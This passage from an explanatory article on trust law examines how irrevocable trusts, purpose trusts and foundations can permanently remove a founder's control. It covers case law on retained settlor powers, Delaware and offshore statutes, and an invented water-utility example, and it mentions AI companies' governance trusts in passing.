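# Irrevocable trusts and purpose trusts as ways of permanently giving up control

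## Trusts, foundations and the powers that make up control

A trust is an arrangement in which one person owns property but must use it for the benefit of someone else, or for a stated aim. Trusts developed in England from the fourteenth century on, and people now use them to provide for children, pay pensions, fund charities and hold companies. A trust is irrevocable if the person who sets it up cannot cancel it and take the property back. A purpose trust is one that serves an aim and has no beneficiaries. In many countries, a foundation, a legal person with assets and a purpose but no owners, plays a similar role. An owner can use any of these to give up control permanently. Two leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have placed some of the control over themselves in bodies of this kind.

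A founder who controls something many people depend on, such as a water supply or a payment network, may sincerely promise to use it well. But the promise won't protect those people if the founder changes course, sells the business, or dies and leaves it to a less scrupulous heir. A trust can put much of the founder's control beyond his or her reach. How much depends on the document that creates the trust, because control over a company consists of separate powers, and a founder can give some away in good faith while keeping others that have much the same effect.

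### How a trust works

The settlor puts property into the trust. The trustee holds that property and must use it as the trust's terms require, which are usually written in a document called the trust instrument. A beneficiary is a person for whose benefit the trustee holds the property, and who can go to court to enforce the trust. These roles can overlap. A settlor may even declare himself or herself trustee, which creates a trust but leaves the settlor in control of the property. The *Uniform Trust Code* (National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, 2000), a model law that most American states have since enacted in some version, bars the same person from being both sole trustee and sole beneficiary.

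To create the usual kind of trust, the settlor must show that they intend to create it, specify the property, identify the beneficiaries (or a purpose that the law accepts) and transfer the property to the trustee. With shares, the company completes the transfer by registering the trustee as the shareholder. Ownership is then split between the trustee and the beneficiaries. The trustee has legal title, which is the ownership that banks, buyers and registrars recognise. The beneficiaries have the right to benefit from the property, which lawyers call the equitable interest because the English courts of equity first protected it.

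As Thévenoz explains in *Trusts* (2014), trust property therefore forms a separate fund that the trustee's own creditors, spouse and heirs cannot reach, and the beneficiaries can reclaim property that the trustee wrongly transfers, unless the recipient paid for it in good faith and had no notice of their interest. This means a trust can survive its trustee's bankruptcy or death, which matters a good deal to a founder who wants an arrangement to last.

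A trustee's duties are fiduciary, so the trustee must use the powers of the office for the trust's purposes and not for personal ends. The main duty is loyalty. Under the Uniform Trust Code, if a trustee buys trust property personally, a beneficiary can have the sale undone even if the trustee acted honestly and paid a fair price. Trustees must also act with the care of a prudent person and treat the beneficiaries impartially. The settlor can relax much of this in the trust instrument, but not the core obligation to act in good faith, in accordance with the trust's purposes and for the beneficiaries' benefit. Beneficiaries who suspect a breach can ask a court to stop it, make the trustee repay a loss or remove the trustee.

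Thévenoz notes that the settlor's legal role ends once the trust exists, unless the settlor is also the trustee or has expressly reserved some benefit or power. In practice, most settlors keep a role, often as "protector", the usual name for someone other than the trustee who holds powers over a trust.

### What a trust adds to a promise

Common law courts seldom enforce a promise given for nothing in return, so a bare promise usually binds little more than the founder's conscience. A contract is legally binding, but the other party can agree to release the founder or accept money to ignore a breach. A gift transfers control permanently, but it leaves the recipient free to do anything with the property. A trust transfers property as a gift does, but with an obligation that stays attached to it.

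A company also differs from a trust in that it is a legal person and owns its own assets. American courts treat a trust as a relationship, so the trustee holds title to the assets. *Upon Further Consideration The Case for Trusts as Contracts* points out that everyday speech gets this wrong by treating the trust itself as the owner. A company's directors also answer to whoever holds the votes, so a founder who writes a noble purpose into the charter but keeps the votes can usually remove it later.

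Langbein (1995), in *The Contractarian Basis of the Law of Trusts*, disputes the line between trust and contract. He argues that a trust is essentially a deal between settlor and trustee about how to manage and distribute property, and that it works just like a contract for the benefit of a third party. The American Law Institute's *Restatement* of trust law, which courts often follow, instead treats the creation of a trust as a transfer of property. Langbein concedes that his account does not fit the self-declared trust, since nobody can contract with himself. The disagreement makes limited difference to a founder, because on either view the trustee manages the property and the beneficiaries have rights in the arrangement. Langbein's account does highlight that the duties of loyalty and prudence give way to what the parties agree. This bears on permanence because a settlor who drafts the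 instrument also largely determines the trustee's duties.

### Foundations and charitable trusts

A foundation achieves a similar result through a new legal person, which its founder endows with assets and a purpose. The foundation owns those assets itself, as a company would, but it has no shareholders or members, and the board that runs it answers to no owner. This form is used mainly in the civil law countries of continental Europe, where a public authority commonly supervises foundations. Americans use the word more loosely, and an American "foundation" is often a charitable trust or a nonprofit corporation.

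Charitable trusts pose a separate problem because they have no beneficiary in the ordinary sense who could sue. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a charitable purpose is the relief of poverty, the advancement of education or religion, the promotion of health, a governmental or municipal purpose, or another purpose that benefits the community. The list goes back to an English statute of 1601. The trustee owes loyalty to the purpose, and a public official, in the United States normally the state attorney general, enforces that duty on the public's behalf. Attorneys general have many charities to oversee and many other duties.

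People who merely stand to gain from a charitable trust generally cannot sue to enforce it. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a chapter of an American casebook, gives the example of *Russell v. Yale University*, in which the courts denied standing to a group of alumni donors, some students and an heir of the settlor. Under the rule given in the casebook, the settlor cannot enforce the trust either, unless its terms allow it. The Uniform Trust Code, however, lets the settlor sue to enforce the trust, as the attorney general can.

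### Votes without profits

A share in a company normally carries a vote and a claim on profits, but a company can separate the two. Each share has one vote by default in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. The Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* allows a company's charter to give any share more or fewer votes. A company can therefore issue a small class of shares with all the votes and a large class with all the dividends. A founder can then put the voting shares in trust without moving the investors' money.

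Delaware law also provides for voting trusts, in which shareholders transfer shares to a trustee who votes them for a period set by the agreement. The shareholders typically keep receiving the dividends, and they regain their votes when the period ends.

Whoever holds the votes elects the directors, who run the company and choose its chief executive. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, a board also needs the shareholders' approval to sell all or substantially all of the company's assets. The Uniform Trust Code requires a trustee who holds shares to vote them in the best interests of the beneficiaries, and according to its official comments, this responsibility is greater when the trustee holds a controlling block. A trustee of a charitable trust must vote to further the charitable purpose.

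Some founders also change the directors' duties by making the company a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* enforces this duty only lightly. A director satisfies it with a decision that is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, not the people meant to benefit, and the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

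### The powers that make up control

The power to revoke a trust effectively includes the others. Under the Uniform Trust Code, while a trust is revocable by the settlor, the trustee owes duties only to the settlor and may follow the settlor's directions even when they contradict the trust's terms. A power to amend the instrument can be nearly as broad, since a person who can change any clause can change who gets the property. The instrument can also give such a power to a third person.

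A trust instrument may also give someone the power to appoint and remove trustees at will, without going to court. If it doesn't, a settlor can still ask a court to remove a trustee, but the court will require grounds, such as a serious breach of trust or persistent failure to do the job.

Lawyers distinguish the power to direct from the power to veto. The holder of a power to direct starts the action, and the trustee mostly just carries it out. Under the 2000 text of the code, the trustee may refuse only if the direction plainly contradicts the trust's terms or the trustee knows it would be a serious breach of the holder's own duty. With a veto, the trustee makes the decision and the holder can only block it. The code presumes that someone who directs a trustee on behalf of others holds a fiduciary power, which must serve the trust's purposes. The trust instrument can override that presumption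 and create a personal power, which the holder may use in their own interest.

The holder of legal title has the power to vote the shares unless the trust instrument provides otherwise. The remaining powers, to get information and to enforce the trust, are easy to overlook. The settlor of an irrevocable trust may petition under the code for a trustee's removal, but has no right to an annual report or any other information about the trust. The right to petition is of little use to a settlor who cannot find out what the trustee has done.

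### An invented example

Ruth Okell founded Fenwater, a Delaware company whose software runs the water supply of forty towns. Fenwater has 1,000 voting shares, which pay no dividends, and 10 million non-voting shares, which do. Okell owns all the voting shares and 3 million of the others, and she is the chief executive. She transfers the voting shares to three trustees, who are to use the votes to keep the towns' water safe and affordable. Assume that this purpose counts as charitable and that the state whose law governs the trust has enacted the Uniform Trust Code. Under the trust instrument, the trust is irrevocable, Okell can replace any trustee, and the trustees need her consent before they vote to sell or merge the company.

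| Power | Who holds it after the transfer | Has it left Okell? |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the trust | Nobody | Yes |
| Amend the instrument | Nobody, though a court may have some power to | Yes |
| Vote the shares and elect the board | The trustees, by majority | Yes |
| Direct the trustees | Nobody | Yes |
| Veto a sale or merger | Okell | No |
| Appoint and remove trustees | Okell | No |
| Receive information | The trustees and the attorney general | In part: she has no right to reports on the trust, but she sees the company's affairs as chief executive |
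| Enforce the trust in court | The attorney general and Okell | No, but she now shares it |

Okell can truthfully announce that she has given up every vote in Fenwater. Suppose the trustees lose faith in her and plan to elect directors who will dismiss her. She cannot vote or tell the trustees how to vote, but she can replace two of them before the meeting. The trustees know this, so she may never have to do it. Her veto gives her less power because she can use it to stop a sale but not to force one.

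Courts have tests for when a settlor has kept so much power that no real trust exists, but the borderline is unclear. Under the Hague Convention on trusts, which the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987* brought into United Kingdom law, a settlor's reserved powers are "not necessarily inconsistent" with a trust. Lupoi, a scholar of comparative trust law, objects that the convention contains no guideline for deciding when they are inconsistent.

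Suppose instead that Okell strikes out both clauses and lets the trustees choose their own successors. She then gives up much more control. She keeps her dividends, her right to go to court over a breach, and her job for as long as the board wants her. If Fenwater is a public benefit corporation, her 3 million shares probably do not let her sue over its public benefit. The Delaware Code counts proportions of shares by votes when shares carry unequal votes, and on that reading only the trustees reach the 2% threshold for such a suit.

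Okell can no longer break her promise alone, but the forty towns now depend on three trustees whom they did not choose and cannot remove. Under the theory of freedom as non-domination, people are unfree while someone else could interfere with them at will, so it matters a great deal who can hold the trustees to account. The townspeople cannot themselves sue the trustees, but they can write to the attorney general.

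## What makes a trust irrevocable, and how retained powers undo it

Okell's trust is irrevocable, so she cannot cancel it. But when a trust is irrevocable, someone may be able to change its terms, it may end, and its trustees may not be independent of the founder.

An irrevocable trust may still be easy to amend if the instrument lets the settlor, the trustees or someone else rewrite its terms. American courts often treat an unrestricted power to amend as including a power to revoke. A narrow power to amend weakens irrevocability less. In a New Zealand case discussed below, the trustees could amend the deed only to improve the trust's administration, and only if satisfied that the change would not prejudice the beneficiaries' general interests.

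Irrevocable trusts also end, and many have a date by which the trustee must hand over the property. One trust in this section had a limit of 21 years. Another had a limit of 80 years, but its trustee could choose any earlier date. A settlor who is also the trustee can keep voting the trust's shares for life. Irrevocability binds only the settlor, so beneficiaries or a court can sometimes end a trust that the settlor cannot.

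### When the instrument is silent

At common law, a settlor can revoke a trust only if he or she reserved the power to do so when creating it, because a trust, like a gift, is complete once the property has changed hands. Section 602 of the Uniform Trust Code reverses this rule by letting the settlor revoke or amend a trust unless its terms expressly make it irrevocable. According to the code's official comments, an instrument that is silent on the point was probably written by a non-professional who wanted a substitute for a will, and people can always change their wills. The reversal does not apply to instruments that settlors signed before their state adopted the code.

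Delaware has not enacted the code and keeps the common law rule. A trust whose document doesn't say whether it can be revoked can therefore be irrevocable in Delaware but revocable in a state that has adopted the code. Fenwater's trust is under the code, so Okell would have kept the power to revoke it if her lawyer had left out the sentence making it irrevocable.

That sentence removes the power to revoke but leaves any other power that has the same effect. Bennett (2020), in *The Illusory Trust Doctrine*, distinguishes three ways courts look past a trust's form. They may find that the trust is a sham, or that the deed, read properly, never created a trust because the settlor kept too much power. Or they may accept the trust as valid but treat the settlor's powers over it as property that creditors or a former spouse can share in.

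### Shams

A trust is a sham if the parties sign a deed they do not intend to honour, to mislead others about who owns the property. Judges therefore look beyond the deed to what the parties intended. If the settlor has transferred the property to a separate trustee, both must share the intention, but it is enough that the trustee recklessly goes along with the settlor's plan.

This makes a sham hard to prove. In *Webb v Webb*, a divorce case from the Cook Islands, the trial judge found that the husband had been cavalier in running his trust but had not set it up as a pretence, so it was not a sham. A founder who sincerely wants to give up control has little to fear from this rule. The rule about keeping too many powers is a greater danger, because it can defeat a trust that the founder honestly meant to create.

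### Pugachev and the settlor who keeps too much

Sergei Pugachev founded Mezhprom Bank, a large Russian bank that went into liquidation in 2010. Its liquidator claimed that he owed more than $1 billion. Pugachev fled Russia in January 2011, just after criminal investigations into the bank's collapse began, according to the English High Court judge Birss (2017) in *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank and Another v Sergei Viktorovich Pugachev and Others*. Erskine Chambers' *JSC Mezhdunarodniy Promyshlenniy Bank v Pugachev & Ors* (2017) reports that over the next two years or so he put assets worth about $95 million into five New Zealand trusts. The assets included a London house that had cost £12 million and a holiday home in the Caribbean.

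These were discretionary trusts, in which the trustees choose which beneficiaries receive anything. Pugachev and members of his family were beneficiaries. The trustees were newly formed companies whose directors were some of his lawyers and advisers. On paper, only the trustees could pay him anything from the trusts.

But Pugachev was also the protector. The trustees needed his written consent to distribute money, invest it, remove a beneficiary or vary the deed. He could also add beneficiaries, dismiss trustees "with or without cause" and appoint new ones. Birss reasoned that these powers let Pugachev block payments to anyone else and replace trustees who would not pay him with others who would.

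The trustees were bound by fiduciary duties, so the result depended on whether Pugachev was bound as well. Birss held that Pugachev's powers were personal, so he was not bound. Bennett explains that Birss reached this view mainly because the powers were so extensive and because Pugachev, as both the settlor and a beneficiary, would be expected to act in his own interest. The deeds had therefore never taken the assets away from Pugachev, and his creditors could reach them. Birss accepted that the result might be different if a protector who could never benefit held the same powers.

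The judge also held that, if the powers were fiduciary after all, the trusts were shams, because Pugachev had meant to keep ultimate control and to hide it. The solicitor who served as a director of each trustee company had no intentions of his own and went along with what Pugachev wanted.

Many trust lawyers disliked the decision. Bennett reports that they considered the deeds unremarkable, since modern settlors often keep such powers, and complained that most textbooks say little or nothing about a rule that could void so many trusts. The judge also relied on a New Zealand case, *Clayton v Clayton*, in which the highest court had left the point open. McDermott's *Balance of Power*, a law firm's comparison of the cases, adds that a New Zealand court had already held that Pugachev's power to remove trustees was fiduciary. Some commentators also think a court could have intervened if he had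 replaced an honest trustee with a compliant one.

Bennett defends the result. A trustee whom Pugachev had picked could properly have considered his wishes and paid him everything. Extreme settlor control is also fairly new in English and Commonwealth trust law, so the lack of older cases proves little. The critics have a point about certainty, because no particular power or set of powers triggers the rule, and a lawyer cannot easily tell a client how much control the client can safely keep. But if deeds like Pugachev's are as common as the critics say, many settlors have kept much of what they claim to have given away.

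### Webb v Webb

In 2020 the Privy Council in London, the final court of appeal for the Cook Islands and several offshore financial centres, accepted that a trust can fail in this way. Paul Webb set up a trust in 2005 for himself and his son. He was the settlor and sole trustee, and he appointed himself "consultant", which gave him the power to replace the trustee. When his marriage broke down, his wife asked the court to divide the trust's assets as matrimonial property.

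The Cook Islands Court of Appeal had tested the trust by imagining that Webb tried to recover the property. Under its test, as Bennett recounts, he had given the property away if a critical step in recovering it would need the consent of "a truly independent person" or would be subject to a fiduciary duty that someone could enforce, but not if he could recover it without either check.

Webb failed the test mainly because of a clause that let him replace the beneficiaries, at any time, with anyone he nominated, including himself alone. He held this power as settlor, not as trustee, so he owed nobody a duty when he used it. Had he named only himself, he would have been both sole trustee and sole beneficiary. The Privy Council held that the rights he had kept were "indistinguishable from ownership". His intention to create a trust did not matter, because he had failed to do what creating one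 requires.

The decision carries less weight than the court's standing might suggest. Bennett points out that Webb's lawyers did not dispute that a trust is invalid if the settlor has kept beneficial ownership, so the Privy Council did not have to justify the rule. *More about illusory trusts* argues that the court went beyond *Clayton* by treating rights "tantamount" to ownership as ownership itself. *Untangling the Webb*, by the offshore law firm Collas Crill, reports that some commentators expect trust lawyers to disregard the judgment because of the context in which it arose. Even so, the facts were extreme, and it is hard to see what Webb had given up.

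### Powers that count as property

A court can also leave a trust standing and treat the settlor's power over it as the settlor's property. The leading example is the Privy Council's *Tasarruf Mevduati Sigorta Fonu v Merrill Lynch Bank and Trust Company (Cayman)* (2011). A Turkish state body that takes over failed banks held a $30 million judgment against a businessman, Demirel. He had put about $24 million into two Cayman Islands trusts for himself and his family, and had reserved the power to revoke them at any time. Everyone agreed that the trusts were valid.

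The Cayman courts refused to help the creditor because, on the traditional view, a power to acquire property is not itself property. One English judge wrote in 1886 that it was no more property than the power to write a book or sing a song. The chief justice of the Cayman Islands thought that ignoring this distinction would fundamentally undermine the trust. The Privy Council disagreed. Demirel could take the money whenever he liked and owed nobody a duty in deciding whether to, so his power was equivalent to ownership. The court ordered him to delegate the power to receivers, who could then revoke the trusts and collect the money.

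The answer changes if the settlor needs somebody else's agreement to revoke the trust. The Privy Council discussed a 1931 case in which a woman could revoke her settlement only with her mother's consent. The judge in that case refused to treat her as the owner in substance.

In the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Mark Arnold Clayton v Melanie Ann Clayton* (2016), Mark Clayton had no power to revoke his trust, yet he ended up in much the same position as Demirel. Clayton owned a sawmilling business, and in 1999 he put the land it operated from into the trust. He was the settlor, the sole trustee and one of the discretionary beneficiaries. His two daughters were the "final beneficiaries", who would receive whatever remained after 80 years or on an earlier date the trustee chose.

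The Supreme Court of New Zealand held that Clayton's powers, taken together, were property to be divided on divorce, and that they were worth as much as the trust's entire net assets. It disagreed with the lower court that he could remove every other beneficiary, because he could not remove his daughters as final beneficiaries. But it found that this made no practical difference, since as trustee he could pay all the capital to himself, or allocate everything to himself and then bring the final date forward. The deed let him do this despite a conflict of interest, against the interests of the other beneficiaries and without considering them.

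The court upheld the finding that the trust was not a sham. It declined to decide whether the trust was valid, because the judges had no unanimous view and the couple had already settled. The ruling also depended on the broad definition of property in New Zealand's legislation on relationships, which includes "any other right or interest".

American law reaches a similar result by statute. Under the Uniform Trust Code, the creditors of a living settlor can claim all the property in a revocable trust. If the trust is irrevocable, they can still claim as much as the trustee could pay to the settlor or for the settlor's benefit.

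These rules make it risky for a founder to keep too much power over the trust. If a court treats the founder as the owner of the voting shares, creditors can seize and sell them, or a former spouse can claim some of them. The votes may end up with a stranger, which is one of the outcomes the trust was supposed to prevent.

### Where the courts have stopped

Later courts have not treated every strong power as ownership. In *Law Society v Dua* (2020), English defendants had put homes into trust and then varied the terms to exclude themselves as beneficiaries. The Law Society argued they had never really given the homes away. It lost because, as McDermott explains, the defendants owed fiduciary duties as trustees and so could not reverse their exclusion.

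The most useful limit comes from the Supreme Court of New Zealand's *Cooper v Pinney* (2024). Marcus Pinney's family trust held the farm that he and his partner ran. He was a beneficiary, and he could appoint trustees and dismiss them without giving reasons. After they separated, his partner argued that he could appoint trustees who would give him everything. One appeal judge agreed, calling the powers under the deed "weakly fiduciary".

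The Supreme Court of New Zealand ruled against her because Pinney's powers were not his property. The deed required at least two trustees, who had to act unanimously. Unlike Clayton's deed, it did not release them from their duty to the other beneficiaries, who were Pinney's children and grandchildren. Pinney's power to choose trustees was also fiduciary, and he had to use it for a proper purpose.

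Pinney and Pugachev could both dismiss trustees at will, and both stood to benefit from the trust. The cases came out differently partly because Pugachev could also veto distributions and add beneficiaries, which Pinney could not do, and partly because the courts classified the power to dismiss differently. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a judge will read a duty into a clause that does not mention one, and a settlor may not find out until the case is over. Courts still draw on these decisions, as the High Court of the British Virgin Islands did in October 2025 when it cited *Pugachev*, *Clayton* and the Demirel case in *Access Bank v Orjiako*.

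### Statutes that protect reserved powers

Offshore financial centres compete for trust business, and many settlors want to keep some control. In 2010 a Bermudan court alarmed the industry by holding, in the *AQ Revocable Trust* case, that a settlor's extensive powers made a trust invalid during his lifetime. Bermuda later legislated against that result. McDermott lists the Bahamas, the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands, Guernsey and Jersey as places with similar statutes. Under these laws, a trust is not invalid merely because the settlor has kept certain powers, which generally include powers to revoke or amend the trust, appoint income and capital, and replace the trustees. In some places the settlor may also keep a beneficial interest.

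On its face, such a statute answers the argument that the settlor kept too much to create a trust. McDermott cautions that courts had not yet settled how rigidly the statutes apply, and that a judge might still find no valid trust if a settlor combined permitted powers to keep effective control. The statutes also do not turn a pretence into a genuine trust. Creditors may be able to reach even a valid trust. In Demirel's case, receivers gained control of two trusts that everyone accepted as valid.

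The statutes also make the word "irrevocable" less informative. A settlor in one of these places can leave out the power to revoke but keep the powers to amend the deed, distribute the capital and replace the trustees. The trust is valid, and irrevocable in the narrow sense, but the settlor can still do nearly everything an owner can.

Delaware, like some offshore jurisdictions, lets settlors keep some powers over an irrevocable trust. Its Qualified Dispositions in Trust Act shields certain trusts from their settlors' creditors. The trust must be irrevocable, but it still counts as irrevocable if the settlor can veto distributions, receive income and, within limits, replace the trustee. Anyone relying on a promise to give up control needs to read the whole trust instrument and know which state's or country's law governs it.

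### United States v Byrum

The courts in the cases above mostly asked whether the settlor could get the property back for personal benefit. But a founder can keep running a company without getting the property back, as long as he or she keeps the votes. The American tax authorities faced this problem in the 1972 Supreme Court case *United States v Byrum*.

Milliken Byrum owned at least 71% of the shares in each of three private companies. In 1958 he put some of the shares into an irrevocable trust for his children, with a bank as trustee. He kept the right to vote the trust's shares, to veto their sale, to approve investments, and to replace the bank with another corporate trustee. When he died in 1964, he owned less than half of two of the companies and 59% of the third, but with the trust's shares he still had at least 71% of the votes in all three.

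American estate tax applies to property that a person gave away while alive if they kept either the enjoyment of it or the right to decide who would enjoy it. The government argued that Byrum had kept both. Because his votes elected the directors, who set the dividends, the government argued that he could decide whether the companies paid money to the trust or kept it.

The court rejected this by six votes to three. Justice Powell wrote for the majority that a "right" must be a power that the law recognises and will enforce, and that influence over directors does not qualify. The directors owed duties to the company, and the companies had outside shareholders who could sue if Byrum abused his position. Dividends also depended on how the businesses were doing, and the bank decided whether to pass the money on to the children. The majority did not think that voting control, or the secure job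 that might come with it, amounted to enjoyment of the shares. Justice White dissented, objecting that Byrum had kept control of the companies, and of the income from the shares, until he died.

The majority read the tax code reasonably, but it did not find that Byrum had given up control. Nobody doubted that the trust was valid and irrevocable. Although Byrum could not take back any shares, he still chose the board of every company.

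Congress responded in 1976 and amended the rule in 1978. Under what is now section 2036(b) of the tax code, a person who gives away shares in a controlled corporation but keeps the right to vote them, directly or indirectly, is treated as having kept the enjoyment of the shares, so they count as part of the person's estate. A corporation is controlled if, at any time after the gift and within three years of death, the person owned or could vote at least 20% of its voting power. Shares owned by certain relatives and connected entities count towards the 20%. Giving up the voting rights within three years of death generally does not avoid the tax.

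Section 2036(b) treats voting power as valuable in itself, which the majority in *Byrum* had declined to do. But it only removes a tax advantage, so if Okell had kept the right to vote Fenwater's shares, the trust would still be valid. The shares would count as part of her estate, but the estate could probably deduct their value because they are held for charity. In 1981 the Internal Revenue Service ruled that the section does not cover non-voting shares, so a founder can give away most of a company's value in non-voting shares and keep all the votes.

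### A test for any trust instrument

The question the Cook Islands court asked about Webb also applies to control. Suppose the settlor regrets the transfer, has a good lawyer and wants to decide again how the trustees vote.

1. List the powers that the settlor holds under the trust instrument and the company's charter. Add the powers of anyone whom the settlor can appoint or dismiss.
2. Using only those powers, find the shortest way for the settlor to take the property back. Then find the shortest way to decide how the trustees cast the votes, or to stop them from voting.
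3. For each step, check whether it needs the agreement of someone whom the settlor cannot replace.
4. If it does not, check whether a fiduciary duty forbids the step, whether anyone would learn of a breach in time, and whether that person could sue.

A trust is revocable in substance if the settlor can freely take the property back. A settlor who cannot take back shares placed in trust but can still vote them has given away wealth and kept control, as Byrum did.

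Under her original arrangement, Okell cannot recover her shares, because the trustees hold them for a charitable purpose and she is not a beneficiary. The cases on ownership would probably not apply to her. But she can still gain control of the votes by replacing the trustees, which takes one step and needs nobody's agreement. Whether she may do this to save her own job depends on whether her power to replace them is fiduciary. Even if it is, the attorney general would have to find out and act before the new trustees voted.

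If both clauses are struck out, she can no longer take such a step and would have to persuade two of the three trustees. A reader can't tell from the instrument how hard that would be.

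## Purpose trusts, which hold property for an aim instead of for people

Okell's trust needs no beneficiaries because its aim counts as charitable, so the attorney general can enforce it. Many founders have aims that do not qualify, such as keeping a newspaper independent or stopping a larger rival from buying the family business. A trust for such an aim is called a private, or non-charitable, purpose trust. For more than two centuries, English courts have generally refused to uphold these trusts, but legislators in Delaware and several offshore centres have passed laws allowing them.

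### Why English courts refuse them

The rule goes back to *Morice v The Bishop of Durham*, which the High Court of Chancery decided in 1804. A woman's will left the residue of her personal estate to the bishop, to spend on "such objects of benevolence and liberality" as he most approved of. The bishop claimed nothing for himself. Her relatives' lawyers argued that no court could tell what the words covered, since people had once counted fights between gladiators and wild beasts as objects of liberality. The relatives won the money, and the Lord Chancellor upheld the decision in 1805.

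Sir William Grant, the judge in 1804, reasoned that a person who can dispose of property without any court's control is its owner and not a trustee. *Private Purpose Trusts and the Re Denley Trust 50 Years On* (Morris, 2020) quotes his conclusion: "There must be somebody, in whose favour the court can decree performance." Lawyers call this requirement the beneficiary principle. It rests on the same idea as *Pugachev* and *Webb*, where the settlors had kept so much uncontrolled power that they still owned the property. If a founder gives shares to trustees for a purpose and nobody can sue to enforce it, the trustees effectively own the shares.

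The trust in *Re Astor's Settlement Trusts*, a 1952 case, was close to what some founders now want. Lord Astor had put nearly all the shares of the company that published *The Observer* into trust, and the trustees were to pursue aims that included good relations between nations and the independence of newspapers. The court held the trust void because nobody could enforce it and its purposes were uncertain, according to ITPA's *The Beneficiary Principle under English law*, a tax planning association's review of the cases. The uncertainty makes the enforcement problem worse, because even a willing court cannot supervise a trustee without knowing what the trustee is supposed to do.

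English courts also object to private purpose trusts that tie up property for ever. As Morris explains, such a trust must end within 21 years of the death of a person who was alive when it began and whom the trust instrument identifies. If the instrument identifies nobody, the trust can last only 21 years. A founder therefore cannot use one to bind a company permanently, even with a clear aim and a willing enforcer.

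### Mares, monuments and a sports ground

The courts have made a few exceptions, mostly for looking after animals and maintaining graves or monuments. In 1842 a court upheld a gift of £50 a year for the upkeep of a dead man's favourite black mare. It reasoned that the person who would inherit the rest of his estate could go to court if the trustee misused the money. But that person had little reason to do so. Morris cites an objection by the scholar McKay that the heir in such a case does better if nobody carries out the purpose, because the heir receives the unspent money.

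The Court of Appeal's *Re Endacott, decd.; Corpe v Endacott* (1959) stopped the list of exceptions from growing. Albert Endacott had left the residue of his estate to a parish council in Devon to provide "some useful memorial to myself". The judges held that upholding the gift would go well beyond the decided cases, and one called the exceptions "troublesome, anomalous and aberrant".

Lawyers found a way round the rule ten years later in *Re Denley's Trust Deed* (1969). In 1936 an engineering and decorating company in Cheltenham had put land in trust as a sports ground, mainly for its employees and for anyone else the trustees allowed in. The deed kept within the time limit. Mr Justice Goff upheld the trust because its purpose benefited people whom a court could identify, and those people could sue to enforce it even though they owned no interest in the land.

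Morris thinks *Denley* was wrongly decided because it created a new exception soon after the Court of Appeal had refused to create one. A later judge explained the trust as an ordinary discretionary trust for the employees. Morris objects that the employees could then have jointly ended the trust and taken the land under the rule in *Saunders v Vautier*, which the company plainly did not want. Courts still follow *Denley*, but it would help few founders, because it requires a definite group of people who benefit fairly directly and does not change the time limit.

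### How statutes removed the bar

Hayton, an English trusts scholar, argued that a trust needs someone who can enforce it, but that this person need not benefit from it. The settlor can appoint such a person, called an enforcer. Matthews, another scholar, replied that a right to enforce without any interest in the property turns a trust into something like a contract. Legislatures have mostly sided with Hayton. Bermuda passed its statute in 1989 and revised it in 1998, and the Cayman Islands adopted the Special Trusts (Alternative Regime) Law, known as STAR, in 1997. The Uniform Trust Code followed with section 409.

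Delaware's rule is in section 3556 of title 12 of its code. In August 2025, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13* rewrote much of that section.

| Law | Permitted aims | Duration | Who can enforce | If the aim fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bermuda | Lawful, consistent with public policy and certain enough to carry out | No limit | The person appointed under the instrument, the settlor unless the instrument excludes this, a trustee, or anyone with a sufficient interest; failing them, the attorney general | A court can approve a scheme to change the aim |
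| Cayman Islands (STAR) | Anything lawful and consistent with public policy, for people, purposes or both | No limit | Only an enforcer | A court can reform the trust in line with the settlor's general intent |
| Uniform Trust Code, section 409 | Any valid aim, even one the trustee selects | Enforceable for 21 years, though states can choose another period | The person named in the instrument, or someone a court appoints | Property the aim does not need goes to the settlor or the settlor's successors, unless the instrument provides otherwise |
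| Delaware, section 3556 | Any declared purpose that is not impossible to attain | No limit for company shares | The settlor or an enforcer, but the instrument can give one person the exclusive right | A court redirects the property, unless the instrument provides otherwise |

The model code is poorly suited to permanent transfers. After 21 years nobody can enforce the trust, and any property not needed for the aim goes back to the settlor by default. A founder could therefore call such a trust irrevocable and still recover the shares.

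Delaware has closed both gaps. Under the Delaware Code's *Rule Against Perpetuities; Powers of Appointment; Rule Against Accumulations*, land must generally leave a private trust after 110 years, but shares in a company that owns land do not count as land. If the purpose becomes unlawful or the trust can no longer serve any purpose, the Code bars the property from returning to the settlor. The Court of Chancery, the state's business and trusts court, must then apply the property consistently with what the settlor wanted. The trust instrument can override this, so a reader should check where it sends the property if the trust ends.

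The Cayman regime departs furthest from *Morice*. A STAR trust may have beneficiaries, but they have no right to enforce it unless they are also enforcers. An uncertain aim does not make the trust void at once, because the trust instrument can let someone settle what the aim means, and a court can do so if that fails.

### Why the form suits someone giving up control

Beneficiaries can threaten a founder's plan. If Okell had put Fenwater's voting shares in trust for her children, the trustees would have had to vote in the children's interests, which would have made a rich takeover offer hard to refuse. The children might have agreed among themselves to end the trust and sell. Trustees of a purpose trust can refuse the offer because it does not serve the aim, and no beneficiary can claim a share of the lost profit.

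A purpose trust can still pay people. Under the 2025 Delaware act, receiving money from the trust to further its purpose does not by itself make someone a beneficiary. Morris Nichols' *Delaware Trust Act 2025 Legislative Update* (2025), a client note from a Delaware law firm, explains that recipients therefore do not gain a beneficiary's right to demand accounts or to interfere. The firm also reports that purpose trusts have recently become more popular, particularly for owning businesses. Anthropic chose the form for its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

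But beneficiaries can also block changes, and a purpose trust lacks that protection. The Delaware Code's *Administrative Provisions* allow a living settlor, all serving fiduciaries and all the beneficiaries to rewrite an irrevocable trust by written consent, even against one of its material purposes. A purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so the 2025 act requires the consent of each enforcer instead, unless the instrument provides otherwise. If Okell regretted her gift, she could recover it with the agreement of her trustees and one enforcer. Any of them could refuse, but nobody outside the arrangement could block the change. A founder who wants to rule this out must expressly forbid it in the instrument.

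### An enforcer whom the settlor chose

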